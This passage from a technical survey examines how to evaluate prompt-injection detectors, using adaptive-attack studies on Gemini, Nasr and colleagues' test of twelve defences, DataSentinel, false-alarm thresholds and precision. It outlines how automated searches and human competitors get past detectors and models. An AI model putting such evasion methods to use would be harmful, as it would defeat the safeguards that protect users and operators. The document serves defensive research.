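$$\min_x \sum_i p_i d_i(x) \;\le\; V \;\le\; v .$$

The right-hand inequality holds because adding attacks to the table never raises the value. The left-hand inequality holds because the operator could keep the current probabilities and catch at least that share of any attack. After round 2 in the example, an exact search bounds the value between 15.2% and 27.4%. The actual value is 20.7%.

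An approximate search finds some attack, whose detection rate may be far above the minimum on the left, so the evaluator knows only that $V$ is at most $v$. Similarly, if a single detector catches an attack family 30% of the time, its worst-case detection rate is 30% or lower, but if a search finds no family that it catches less than 90% of the time, its worst-case rate could still be lower than 90%. Nasr and colleagues also conclude that a test can show that a defence is broken, but not that it is robust.

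### A failed search on Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's tests of its Gemini models, in which automated attackers tried to make the model leak a user's private data through an email or calendar tool. Each attacker had to find one text that worked across many conversations it had not seen, and the success rate is the share of those conversations in which the best text worked.

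In the calendar scenario, three search methods (Beam Search, Actor-Critic, and TAP) each succeeded at least 96.8% of the time against Gemini 2.0. Against Gemini 2.5, which Google had trained on such attacks, Beam Search never succeeded, Actor-Critic succeeded 59.6% of the time, and TAP succeeded 94.6% of the time. TAP saw only the model's outputs, while Beam Search also used the probabilities behind them. An evaluator who had run only Beam Search would have concluded that training had solved the problem, even though an attacker with less information could succeed almost every time.

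Shi and colleagues also compared adaptive attacks with static ones on Gemini 2.0 with each of eight added defences. Four of the defences changed the prompt, and four classified the text or the model's response. For the static test, they searched for attacks against the undefended model and then tried them on the defended one. For the adaptive test, they ran the search with the defence in place. They ran both tests with all three kinds of search, but in only one scenario because of the cost. In 16 of the 24 combinations of search and defence, the adaptive attack did at least as well as the static one.

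In the other eight, the static attack did better, even though an adaptive attacker could also have used it. Shi and colleagues suspect that a defence can give the search a noisy or uneven signal without making the model safer, so the search can fail while attacks prepared elsewhere still work. An evaluator should therefore run both tests and keep the lower detection rate, since each rate is an upper limit on the worst case and the lower one is closer to it.

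One of the four classifiers used perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is according to a language model. When its threshold was set to flag 1% of harmless texts, the best static attack succeeded more than 90% of the time. This filter can catch attacks that contain strings of unusual tokens, but it has little signal for detecting attacks written in ordinary language.

### Stand-alone detectors against adaptive attackers

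Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations published the broadest test of this kind in October 2025. They attacked twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Three rely on special prompts, three on training the protected model, four on separate detectors and two on information hidden from the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success near zero, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

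Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search. Gradient methods need access to a model's internal calculations, and the team found them unreliable on text. In reinforcement learning, an attacking language model learns from the scores of its earlier attempts. Evolutionary search keeps a pool of promising candidates and uses a language model to suggest changes to them. The fourth kind was human search, in which more than 500 people competed online for $20,000 in prizes. The team matched the method to the defence, so the figures for different types of defence are not directly comparable.

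The same evolutionary search was run against all four detectors on 80 cases from AgentDojo: ProtectAI's detector, PIGuard, Prompt Guard and Model Armor, a commercial Google product. The attacker received the detector's score and decision after each attempt, and had up to 800 queries per case. The table below gives the success rate of one standard AgentDojo attack before each arrow and that of the search after it. The columns are the language models that the detectors protect. MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama trained to resist injections.

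| Detector | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 Mini | Llama 3.3 70B | MetaSecAlign 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% → 100% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 100% | 5% → 96% |
| ProtectAI | 15% → 90% | 0% → 81% | 31% → 94% | 6% → 94% |
| Prompt Guard | 26% → 94% | 0% → 75% | 35% → 99% | 4% → 95% |
| Model Armor | 28% → 90% | 0% → 56% | 33% → 82% | 4% → 82% |
| PIGuard | 0% → 71% | 0% → 49% | 1% → 61% | 0% → 64% |

An attack counts as successful here only if it gets past the detector and the model carries out the attacker's task, so these success rates are not the detector's miss rates. With Gemini 2.5 Pro behind Prompt Guard, the attacker found at least one text that did both in 94% of cases. In some of the other cases, the detector may have missed texts whose instructions the model then didn't carry out.

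The static column for GPT-5 Mini is zero in every row, including the one without a detector. The model resisted that attack unaided, so an evaluator who used only that attack would learn nothing about the detectors. Under the search, Model Armor and PIGuard lowered the success rate with GPT-5 Mini, but the other two detectors did not. The success rate with ProtectAI is higher than with no detector, but it covers slightly different cases, because Nasr and colleagues left out those in which ProtectAI removed the secret that the attacker was supposed to steal.

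PIGuard resisted the attacks best, but it reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed by the agent built on Gemini 2.5 Pro from 74% without a detector to 39%. The agent also completed 39% with ProtectAI, 59% with Model Armor and 72% with Prompt Guard. Nasr and colleagues doubt that the limited resistance they saw would remain if developers set the detectors to an acceptable false-alarm rate.

Human attackers beat every challenge in the competition without knowing which defences were in place, though they could see the agent's reasoning and actions after each attempt. On 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded on each scenario, while the search succeeded on 69%. This comparison favours the humans, because up to 500 of them worked on a scenario and the search had a single run. Only three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best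 of them succeeded on 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

The competition also shows that success per submission can be a misleading measure. In the Prompt Guard challenge, 9.3% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without the detector and 23.8% with it. This rate also rose for four of the other five models. Prompt Guard probably did not help the attackers. Participants chose how often to submit and earned more for shorter attacks, so anyone with a working attack had good reason to submit many variants. Nasr and colleagues caution that much of the total may come from beginners or from people who repeatedly submitted the same thing.

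They also report that their attacks got past several detectors used together, which weakens the case for flagging a text whenever any detector in a set flags it. They still consider detectors worth having, because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks.

### Retries and attack budgets

If a detector catches each attempt with probability $d$, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts gets through is

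$$1 - d^n .$$

At a detection rate of 95%, 20 attempts give $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

| Detection rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 20 attempts | 100 attempts | 800 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5% | 64% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 99% | 1% | 18% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 55% |

To keep the chance below 5% over 20 attempts, the detector would have to catch more than 99.7% of them.

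Real attempts are not independent, so assuming independence can overestimate or underestimate the chance of success. Most detectors give the same text the same score every time, so sending one text 20 times is no better than sending it once. Applications also differ. Suppose half of them are impossible to attack and a detector in the other half misses one attempt in ten. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the chance that at least one of 20 attempts at a randomly chosen application succeeds is 44%. In general, for a given average miss rate, differences between targets lower the chance of success over many attempts.

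An attacker who learns from earlier attempts is more likely to get at least one past the detector. If each of the first ten attempts has a 5% chance of success and, after the attacker studies the results, each of the next ten has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 94%. The operator can reduce this chance by limiting attempts. If an account locks after three flagged messages, an attacker with a 5% chance per attempt has only a 14% chance of success, unless opening another account is easy.

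Nasr and colleagues' results for PIGuard with Gemini 2.5 Pro show how far off the formula can be. The search succeeded in 71% of cases, and half of those successes took no more than 46 queries, so it had broken about 35.5% of all cases by query 46. A constant chance of about 0.95% per query would produce that figure, but it would also break over 99.9% of cases by query 800. Instead, the search levelled off, usually after 100 to 200 queries, according to Nasr and colleagues. Some cases must be much harder than others, or the search must sometimes get stuck. Running it several times from different starting points might help, since its results varied widely between runs.

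The number of attempts is also ambiguous. An attacker who can query the detector privately sends the victim only the final text, so the operator sees no failed attempts. The count depends on the attack method too. TAP used 2,160 queries to reach 94.6% on Gemini 2.5, but it tested each candidate on a batch of conversations, usually 25 to 50, so it tried roughly 43 to 86 candidates. An attack budget should list separately how many queries the attacker made in preparation, how many messages reached the live system, what the attacker could see after each one, and how much computation the search used.

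Adaptive testing is useful despite the objection that an attacker with unlimited attempts defeats everything. With an unlimited budget, every imperfect detector does get the same score, because for any detection rate $d$ below 100%, $d^n$ falls towards zero as the number of attempts $n$ grows. But real attackers have limited time and money, and a detector that makes an attack take a hundred times as much of either is more useful than one that adds nothing.

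An evaluator can show the difference with a success-by-budget curve, which plots the share of cases broken against the number of queries. Nasr and colleagues draw one for the search and the human attackers. Their medians and final success rates also give two points on the curve for each detector. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search had broken 50% of cases after 13 queries with no detector, 45% after 30 queries with ProtectAI, and 35.5% after 46 queries with PIGuard. After 800 queries, the figures were 100%, 90% and 71%. All three curves rise quickly, so neither detector does much to slow an attacker who can automate the search.

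Reporting the full curve of attacker success against number of attempts is better than reporting success at one budget, because two detectors' curves can cross. A detector that lets through 5% of attackers on the first attempt and 90% within a hundred attempts may suit a service that locks accounts quickly. A detector that lets through 10% on the first attempt and 40% within a hundred would be a better choice for a service that cannot lock anyone out.

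Nasr and colleagues take a stricter view of budgets. They want to know whether a defence works, regardless of how much effort it takes to break, and they argue that a defence is not secure if a cluster of ordinary processors can overcome it in a day. Shi and colleagues report that a highly successful attack on an undefended Gemini 2.0 Flash cost less than $10 to produce. At that price, a curve mainly shows how cheap the attack is. Budgets become more informative as defences improve, and they already help compare detectors that would all fail the stricter test.

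### DataSentinel

A developer can build the search into training, so that the detector learns from attacks aimed at its own weaknesses. In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) present what they call the first game-theoretic method for detecting prompt injection. They use the game to train the detector, not to choose a test mix.

DataSentinel builds on known-answer detection, which gives a separate language model an instruction to repeat a secret key, followed by the text under suspicion. If the model fails to repeat the key, something in the text has probably diverted it, and the system flags the text. DataSentinel makes this model easier to divert so that the system catches injected instructions more often.

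Let $g$ be the detection model. The loss $\ell_{\text{key}}(g, x)$ is small when $g$ repeats the key after reading text $x$, and $\ell_{\text{task}}(x)$ is small when the protected model carries out the attacker's task. In simplified notation, the training problem is

$$\min_g \Big[ \operatorname{mean} \max_x \big( -\ell_{\text{key}}(g,x) - \alpha\, \ell_{\text{task}}(x) \big) + \beta \operatorname{mean}\, \ell_{\text{key}}(g,c) \Big],$$

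where the first average is over pairs of legitimate and injected tasks, the second is over clean texts $c$, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set the balance between the goals. The inner maximization is the attacker's search for a text that leaves the key intact and still controls the protected model. The outer minimization adjusts the detection model so that such texts disrupt the key while clean ones don't.

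In each of three training rounds, a short search updates the attack, and then 500 small training steps update the detector. Training takes about three hours on one graphics processor. Unlike the double-oracle loop, this method trains only on the current round's attacks and does not keep a table of earlier ones, so it does not ensure that the final detector still catches them. To save computation, Liu and colleagues limited the search to attacks of one fixed form, which they acknowledge may make the simulated attacker weaker.

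Across nine existing attacks, the miss rate was at most 0.07, with almost no false alarms. Liu and colleagues then tried three adaptive attacks. In the strongest, the attacker had full access to the detector and the protected model and lacked only the key. The injected task was always sentiment analysis (deciding whether a text is positive or negative), while the application's own task varied. The miss rate was at most 0.06 for six of the seven application tasks, but 0.87 when the application was also doing sentiment analysis.

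The strongest attack had an average miss rate of about 0.14 over the seven tasks, which obscures a case where the detector catches only 13% of attacks. Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker who wants a different answer to the same task can inject misleading data instead of an instruction, which leaves the detection model with no injected instruction to follow.

The inner search helped against the attacks Liu and colleagues tested. A version of DataSentinel trained without it missed 16% to 43% of the strongest adaptive attacks on the six easier tasks. But alternating training was not enough on its own. When they trained an ordinary classifier the same way, it flagged 30% to 72% of clean texts, depending on the application's task.

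DataSentinel did badly in later tests. In *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025) found an attack that its training search had not covered, which brought detection below 13% in almost all cases. Nasr and colleagues also tested DataSentinel as one of their twelve defences. Their reinforcement-learning attacker bypassed it in every case, and the protected model performed the attacker's task about as well as it would have with no defence.

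Nasr and colleagues note a similar pattern in image recognition. Training against a fixed set of attacks failed, while searching for new attacks during training gave real protection, but only against the type of attack the search covered. DataSentinel's minimax objective likewise considers only the worst case among attacks its inner search could reach, so its reported miss rates are weak evidence of how it handles other attacks.

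### Hidden and refreshed test sets

A search also produces new test data, which starts to lose value as soon as the evaluator publishes it. Developers may train on it directly, as PIGuard's did with part of BIPIA. Suppose a detector catches 70% of new attacks from the same source as the test, but it trained on 40% of the published test attacks and learned to catch all of those. It will score 82% on the test.

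Developers can also overfit a test set without training on it. Suppose a developer builds 20 versions of a detector, each of which would catch 70% of attacks in the long run, and releases the one that does best on a public set of 500 attacks. Chance makes each measured rate vary by about two points. If the versions err independently, the best of the 20 will score around 74% on average, although it is no better than the others.

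Even attacks that no developer has copied go out of date. Shi and colleagues tested a set of 1,799 prompts containing attacks they had optimized against Gemini 2.0. The attacks succeeded 92% of the time on that model but 18% on Gemini 2.5. The set used tools that were absent from the newer model's training, so memorization doesn't fully explain the drop. A new adaptive search against Gemini 2.5 then reached 94.6% in the calendar scenario, and Shi and colleagues acknowledge that without it they would have overestimated the model's robustness. Training did help, since TAP's success in the email scenario fell from 99.8% to 53.6%, but it helped far less than the results from the old attacks implied. These figures are for a language model, but the same thing could easily happen with a stand-alone detector trained on last year's attacks.

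Developers cannot train on a test set as long as it stays hidden. But if a detector runs only on its developer's servers, the evaluator has to send the texts there, where the developer could see them. Repeated submissions also leak information, since a developer can make small changes and keep whichever raise the score. The evaluator can limit this by restricting the number of submissions and rounding the published results. Secrecy also prevents readers from checking whether the attacks still work, whether the labels are right and how the evaluator drew the families, all of which can change the minimum. A hidden set also becomes outdated as attackers change their methods.

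Refreshing the attack set keeps it from going out of date but makes scores hard to compare over time. If a detector catches 80% of one year's attacks and 60% of the next year's, the detector may have become worse, or the attacks may have become harder. The evaluator can tell which happened by running some older detectors on every new set. If those detectors also lose about 20 points, the attacks are probably harder.

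New attacks can also be unfair to particular detectors. If the evaluator finds them by searching against PIGuard, they will tend to exploit PIGuard's weaknesses, and other detectors will look better than they are. It is fairer to run the same search, with the same budget, separately against each detector. The benchmark is then mainly a procedure that produces a new set of attacks each time. Google already does something similar with Gemini, running its adaptive attacks continuously on past, current and future versions.

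Developers can train against a known procedure too, and Nasr and colleagues warn against treating their attacks as a target to beat. Combining the methods may be most practical. The evaluator would publish the rules, the budgets and a small sample of attacks, keep the current set hidden, and release it when a new one replaces it. Outsiders could then check the old results, and developers would get new training data once it could no longer affect the score.

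## False alarms and the threshold behind a worst-case figure

A detector that flags every input has a worst-case detection rate of 100% and is useless. Deepset v2 comes close to this in Fomin's test, catching 99.8% of attacks with 82.4% false alarms. A program that flagged 82.4% of inputs at random, without reading them, would catch 82.4% of every attack family. Yet an evaluator who looked only at the lowest detection rate would recommend Deepset over ProtectAI v2, which has 4.2% false alarms but catches just 8% of indirect injections. (Fomin gave both detectors whole conversations as plain text with a label for each speaker, and this format may have affected the results.)

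### Limiting false alarms in the worst case

Detection at a fixed false-alarm rate is a common measure, and an evaluator can extend it to the worst case by declaring a second plausible set, this time of harmless inputs. The two-sided worst case is then the lowest detection rate over the plausible attacks, at a threshold that keeps the highest false-alarm rate over the plausible harmless inputs within a limit $\beta$. If $d_i(t)$ is the detection rate on attack family $i$ at threshold $t$, and $f_j(t)$ is the false-alarm rate on harmless family $j$, it equals

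$$D_\beta = \max_t \min_i d_i(t) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_j f_j(t) \le \beta .$$

Raising the threshold lowers both rates or leaves them unchanged, so the best permitted threshold is the lowest one that satisfies the limit. The evaluator can find it in three steps:

1. For each harmless family, find the lowest threshold $t_j$ at which the detector flags no more than $\beta$ of its texts.
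2. Take the highest of these thresholds, $t^* = \max_j t_j$.
3. Measure every attack family at $t^*$ and report the lowest detection rate.

Allowing mixtures of the harmless families doesn't change the answer, just as with attack families. A detector that gives every text the same score can only flag everything or nothing. With any false-alarm limit below 100%, it has to flag nothing, so its two-sided worst case is zero.

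In *PIShield* (2025), Zou, Liu and colleagues tested nine detectors on six harmless datasets and eight attack datasets. PIShield, their own method, is a linear probe that looks for signs of an instruction in a language model's activations. PromptArmor, another of the nine, asks a language model whether a text contains an injection. These are the results for six of the detectors, each at its own default setting:

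| Detector | Average false alarms | Highest false alarms | Average detection | Lowest detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIShield | 0.5% | 2% | 98.6% | 94% |
| Prompt Guard | 40.3% | 93% | 91.3% | 63% |
| DataSentinel | 33.6% | 100% | 89.6% | 56% |
| PromptArmor | 1.3% | 4% | 54.1% | 7% |
| InjecGuard | 8.2% | 33% | 33.7% | 0% |
| PIGuard | 0.7% | 3% | 29.8% | 0% |

Without a limit on false alarms, Prompt Guard and DataSentinel have the best worst-case results after PIShield. With a limit of 5% on every harmless dataset, both exceed it at these settings, and only PIShield, PromptArmor and PIGuard meet it. The limit needs to apply to each dataset and not just to the average, because InjecGuard would meet a 10% limit on average but flags a third of the texts in NarrativeQA, a set of long stories.

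DataSentinel's result depends on which harmless texts count as plausible. It flags at most 1% of the harmless texts in the four datasets of short inputs, but all of those in the two datasets of long inputs. An operator could therefore use it in an application that reads only short texts, but not in one that summarises reports. Length can cause false alarms by itself. For detectors that cannot read a long text at once, Zou and colleagues split the text into segments and flagged the whole text if the detector flagged any segment. If a detector has a 1% chance of flagging each harmless segment, independently, it will flag 18% of harmless documents with 20 segments.

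PIShield's lead warrants some caution because its design assumes that harmless data rarely contain instructions. Its developers trained it on ordinary text with and without inserted instructions, but real emails often contain harmless ones, such as a manager's request for a report by Friday. A family of such emails might raise PIShield's highest false-alarm rate well above 2%.

The case for using the worst family is weaker for harmless inputs than for attacks. An attacker will look for the family that the detector misses, but users don't usually choose their requests to cause false alarms. For a service with a steady mix of users, it may be more realistic to use the expected proportions of harmless texts, or a mix that limits each family's share. The worst family matters more when the same detector serves many separate customers, because one of them may send only legal documents.

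### Fixing one threshold in advance

Evaluators often choose a new threshold for each benchmark so that the detector flags, say, 1% of that benchmark's harmless texts. This method makes detectors easier to compare on one benchmark, and Liu's comparison of PIGuard and Prompt Guard 2 used it. But it relies on information that isn't available in deployment, where incoming texts aren't labeled by dataset.

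The effect on the worst case is always in the detector's favour. Suppose benchmark $i$ has its own attacks and harmless texts, and $t_i$ is the lowest threshold that satisfies the limit on its harmless texts. A single threshold that satisfies the limit on all of them must be at least $t^* = \max_i t_i$. Detection cannot rise with the threshold, so

$$\min_i d_i(t^*) \;\le\; \min_i d_i(t_i).$$

The minimum with retuned thresholds is therefore an upper bound on what the detector achieves with one threshold.

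Jacob and colleagues' results show how large the difference can be. They built a benchmark called PromptShield and trained a detector of the same name from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They set four thresholds on requests from applications, then measured false alarms on ordinary chatbot conversation at the same thresholds.

| False alarms on application requests | False alarms on conversation | Detection rate |
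|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.61% | 95.4% |
| 0.5% | 1.03% | 89.2% |
| 0.1% | 0.18% | 65.6% |
| 0.05% | 0.06% | 53.7% |

If the false-alarm limit is 1% and only application requests count, the detection rate is 95.4%. If the limit also covers conversation, the operator needs a threshold slightly above the one in the second row, and detection falls to about 89%. At a limit of 0.1%, the detection rate is 65.6% for application requests alone and between 53.7% and 65.6% when conversation also counts.

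Whether conversation belongs in the plausible set depends on who runs the detector. Jacob and colleagues distinguish an application developer, who screens only the application's own requests, from a model provider, who may screen everything sent to the model, including a huge volume of chat. They also trained a second version of their detector without conversation data. At the strictest threshold, it caught 70.9% of attacks, more than the first version, but flagged 0.32% of conversations. An application developer should therefore prefer the second version, while a model provider should prefer the first.

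A threshold fixed in advance should also be chosen on data outside the test. Jacob and colleagues set theirs on the evaluation data and say that, in retrospect, they should have used the validation data (a separate sample held back for such choices). Their detector therefore meets its false-alarm targets by construction, and the same threshold might miss them on new data, as Biswas found with released detectors. For the linear probe, Fomin compared a threshold of 0.5 with the best threshold for each dataset. Using 0.5 lowered F1 by 17 points on BIPIA and 8 points on the deepset collection, but by less than one point on two other datasets.

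A threshold value has no fixed meaning, even for detectors with the same design. Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times, changing only the random seed, and chose each threshold to maximise F1 on validation data. The thresholds ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the classifiers performed almost equally well. A developer who retrains a detector therefore has to set its threshold again before the test.

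An operator can still use several thresholds if the application can distinguish between kinds of input. For instance, the operator can set one threshold beforehand for text from emails and another for text from tools. Shire and Kim suggest testing thresholds that depend on a text's source or format, but they warn that attackers may control the format. If the threshold is higher for a certain format, attackers will use that format.

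The evaluator also has to choose the false-alarm limit, which can matter as much as the choice of detector. Fomin measured the probe's detection rate at three false-alarm rates, each averaged over the purely harmless datasets. At 4.4% false alarms, the probe's lowest detection rate for any attack category is 62.7%, on jailbreaks. The lowest falls to 54.1% at 3.0% false alarms and 11.5% at 0.4%, both on extraction attempts. Prompt Guard 2, which operates at 0.4%, catches at least 36.7% of every category that Fomin could test it on, which excludes injections in tool responses. Over those categories, it has the better worst case at 0.4%, although the probe catches more plain harmful requests (45.8% against 36.7%). The probe has the better worst case at the looser limits only because Prompt Guard 2's default setting doesn't use the extra false alarms they allow. Publishing $D_\beta$ for several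 values of $\beta$ would let each operator find the result for their own limit.

### How many flags are correct

A false-alarm rate of 0.1% sounds negligible, but harmless inputs usually far outnumber attacks. If a fraction $\pi$ of inputs are attacks, the detection rate is $d$ and the false-alarm rate is $f$, the fraction of flags that are correct is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f} .$$

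At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, the PromptShield detector catches 65.3% of the attacks in Jacob and colleagues' full benchmark, while the first Prompt Guard catches 9.4%. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, a million inputs contain 100 attacks and 999,900 harmless texts. PromptShield would then catch about 65 of the attacks and flag about 1,000 harmless texts, so only about 6% of its flags would be correct.

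| Detector and false-alarm rate | Attacks caught, of 100 | False alarms | Correct flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptShield, 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| PromptShield, 0.1% | 65 | 1,000 | 6.1% |
| PromptShield, 0.05% | 48 | 500 | 8.7% |
| Prompt Guard, 0.1% | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

Catching more attacks would not make the flags much more reliable. If a detector caught all 100 attacks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate, ten out of eleven flags would still be false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct at its present detection rate, PromptShield could raise only about 65 false alarms per million inputs, a rate of 0.0065%.

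The result depends heavily on the assumed attack rate of one in 10,000. If one input in 100 were an attack, 87% of PromptShield's flags would be correct at the 0.1% setting. Shire and Kim did the same calculation for their strongest classifier and found that its precision is 89% when one input in ten is an attack and 7% when one in a thousand is. The usual test set is about half attacks, so precision measured on it is almost no guide to precision when attacks are rare.

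A detector with low precision can still be useful, because the harm from a false alarm depends on how flagged texts are handled. If a human reviews them, the reviewer reads about 16 texts for each attack with PromptShield and about 107 with Prompt Guard. If the application drops them, the operator might accept losing one harmless input in a thousand to stop two thirds of attacks. That rate is harder to accept for an agent that reads 50 tool outputs per task. If false alarms are independent, a rate of 0.1% per output interrupts about 5% of harmless tasks.

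PromptShield's lead over Prompt Guard comes partly from having trained on attacks similar to many in the test. Jacob and colleagues tested it on datasets absent from its training, but many of the test attacks used the same four basic strategies as the training attacks, with different wording. Model size also matters, since a version of PromptShield based on a much smaller model catches 31.5% of attacks at a 0.1% false-alarm rate. Rates this low are hard to measure, because a 0.1% rate on a test set of about 24,000 texts means at most about 24 false alarms.

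### Harmless texts that resemble attacks

Some harmless texts contain the same words as attacks. A programmer may ask how to protect a system prompt, and a teacher may ask for an explanation of prompt injection. The InjecGuard paper introduced NotInject, a set of harmless prompts containing words common in injections, to test whether detectors flag prompts for those words alone. According to Shire and Kim, the paper acknowledges that NotInject may understate the problem on realistic prompts because its prompts are built around a list of words.

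PIDS-Bench tests seven detectors on an ordinary test set and five stress sets, which Shire and Kim froze and published with digital fingerprints so that anyone can detect later changes. One stress set contains 1,472 harmless prompts about security, instructions and model behaviour. Shire and Kim selected 872 of these by topic from three public collections and wrote the other 600 to be difficult. The first three detectors in the table below are classifiers they trained themselves. TF-IDF is a simple classifier that scores single words and pairs of words. The table uses a threshold of 0.5 or the detector's own default decision.

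| Detector | F1 on ordinary test | False alarms, public prompts | False alarms, written prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.988 | 31.4% | 48.1% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 46.1% | 48.4% |
| TF-IDF | 0.966 | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 8.3% | 41.0% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 82.5% | 77.3% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 0.569 | 23.7% | 9.7% |
| Prompt Guard 2, 86M | 0.539 | 10.2% | 22.3% |

DeBERTa has a nearly perfect F1, yet it flags almost a third of the public prompts. Shire and Kim trained each of their own three detectors five times and tried every threshold. No threshold gave both an F1 of at least 0.95 and a false-alarm rate of at most 10% on the public prompts. The lowest false-alarm rates that kept F1 at 0.95 averaged 22.6% for DeBERTa, 27.7% for DistilBERT and 24.1% for TF-IDF.

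Raising the threshold slightly removes few false alarms, because most of them have high scores. In one training run, DeBERTa gave 32% of the security prompts a score of at least 0.9 and 63% a score of at most 0.1. The usual recalibration methods cannot help either, because they keep the texts ranked in the same order. When Shire and Kim halved DeBERTa's calibration error this way, its false-alarm rate on the security prompts stayed at 38.25%.

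Low false-alarm rates are still possible at thresholds that catch fewer attacks, but the requirement of 0.95 for F1 rules those thresholds out. When Shire and Kim chose the threshold using the answers to the security prompts, DistilBERT could meet even a 5% limit on that set, but it then caught 78.9% of ordinary test attacks. The exhaustive search also covered only the three detectors they trained. ProtectAI v2 meets the 10% limit on the public prompts at its default threshold, though its F1 is below 0.95.

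An evaluator has to consider missed attacks and false alarms together. DistilBERT, for example, catches only 43.5% of attacks about programming. It flags 2.9% of harmless programming texts but 25.4% of harmless legal texts, although the legal rate varied widely between training runs. Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms on legal texts but miss even more attacks about programming, and lowering it would do the reverse. DistilBERT's false-alarm rate averages 7.4% over the four subjects, so a reader who saw only the average would not know how high the rate is on legal texts.

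Format can make false alarms more frequent. Shire and Kim took harmless prompts from the security set and either wrapped them in JSON, a data format common in tool outputs, or put text resembling a system prompt in front of them. DeBERTa flagged 72% of the JSON versions and 92% of those with the false system prompt. These prompts combined a difficult subject with an unusual format, so the rates don't show how often the detector would flag JSON from a weather service.

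### Why extra training examples cured only one group

Developers often respond to false alarms by adding similar harmless texts to the training data. Shire and Kim added 419 harmless prompts with security language, none of them from the test, and retrained the two neural classifiers.

| Detector | Written prompts, before → after | Public prompts, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 48.1% → 0.1% | 31.4% → 31.0% |
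| DistilBERT | 48.4% → 1.2% | 46.1% → 39.0% |

False alarms almost disappeared on the prompts that Shire and Kim wrote, while DeBERTa's rate on the public prompts did not measurably change. DistilBERT's improvement on the public prompts was too uneven across the five training runs to be reliable. F1 on the ordinary test stayed the same, although it fell slightly on the specialised subjects. If the plausible set had contained only Shire and Kim's prompts, the evaluator would have concluded that the problem was solved.

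Shire and Kim attribute this to the added examples, which resembled the written prompts much more closely than they did the public ones. The classifiers seem to have learned that this style of security text is harmless, without learning what generally separates harmless security text from attacks. False alarms on the public prompts showed no trend as the number of added examples grew from 100 to 419. Shire and Kim did not test whether examples resembling the public prompts would work, so the remedy may have failed only because it used the wrong examples.

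The content and source of the public prompts help explain the remaining false alarms. DeBERTa flagged 59% of the prompts that give the model a role, set up a fictional scene or tell it to run something, compared with 25% of the others. The source still mattered after Shire and Kim accounted for this difference. DeBERTa flagged 37% of the prompts from LMSYS, a collection of real chatbot conversations, but 18% from OpenAssistant and 5% from Dolly. The training data included paraphrased prompts from OpenAssistant and Dolly but nothing from LMSYS, which fits the drop in performance on unseen sources in Fomin's tests. Shire and Kim have not retrained the model with each source left out, which would test this explanation directly.

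Some of the flagged prompts might really be attacks. Jacob and colleagues filtered LMSYS before using it because it contains some jailbreaks and other harmful requests. But two people on Shire and Kim's project independently checked whether 200 of the security prompts were harmless. They disagreed on only one, and the first checker counted 197 as harmless. Mislabelling on that scale cannot explain a false-alarm rate of 31%, although a broader definition of an attack might include more of the role-playing prompts.

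### From stress sets to ordinary traffic

The rates on NotInject and PIDS-Bench's security prompts do not estimate how many false alarms an operator will see. Their creators chose the texts because they are difficult, and most applications receive few like them. On the harmless texts in PIDS-Bench's ordinary test set, DeBERTa's false-alarm rate is 1.24%. If a fraction $s$ of harmless traffic resembles the public security prompts and the rest resembles the ordinary test set, the overall rate is

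$$f = 1.24\% \cdot (1-s) + 31.4\% \cdot s .$$

The overall false-alarm rate is 1.5% when $s$ = 1%, as might be the case for a general assistant. It rises to 4.3% when $s$ = 10% and to 16.3% when $s$ = 50%, which might be the case for a tool that helps security staff. Even the ordinary rate is uncertain, because a language model paraphrased the harmless prompts in that test set, and real users may write differently.

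An evaluator can account for this by setting a separate false-alarm limit for each harmless family, for example 0.1% for ordinary requests and 5% for security questions, and choosing a threshold that satisfies every limit. For a general assistant, the limit on ordinary requests controls most of the false alarms, and the other protects the few users who ask security questions.

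## Estimating the lowest detection rate from limited samples

Even at a fixed threshold, an evaluator measures detection rates on a limited number of attacks. The lowest of several such measurements tends to be too low. Suppose a detector catches exactly 80% of attacks in each of ten families, and the evaluator tests it on 100 independent attacks from each. The standard error of each measured rate (its typical distance from the true rate) is

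$$\sqrt{\frac{d(1-d)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{100}} = 0.04,$$

or 4 points. The lowest of ten normally distributed values is on average 1.54 standard deviations below their mean, so the expected minimum is about 74%. The evaluator would report a weak family although none of the ten is weak.

### Why the lowest estimate is biased

Let $\hat d_i$ be the measured rate for family $i$, and let $i^*$ be the family that is truly weakest. The lowest measured rate can't be higher than the one measured for $i^*$, and it is lower whenever bad luck puts another family below it. On average, therefore,

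$$\mathbb{E}\big[\min_i \hat d_i\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\hat d_{i^*}\big] = d_{\min}.$$

The mirror image of this problem, the highest of several noisy averages, is the subject of work by van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*. Applied to the minimum, his result says that the bias disappears only if a truly weakest family is certain to have the lowest measured rate. He also cites an upper limit on the bias. With $k$ families and standard errors $s_i$, it is

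$$\sqrt{\frac{k-1}{k}\sum_i s_i^2},$$

which is 12 points in the example, twice the actual bias of 6.

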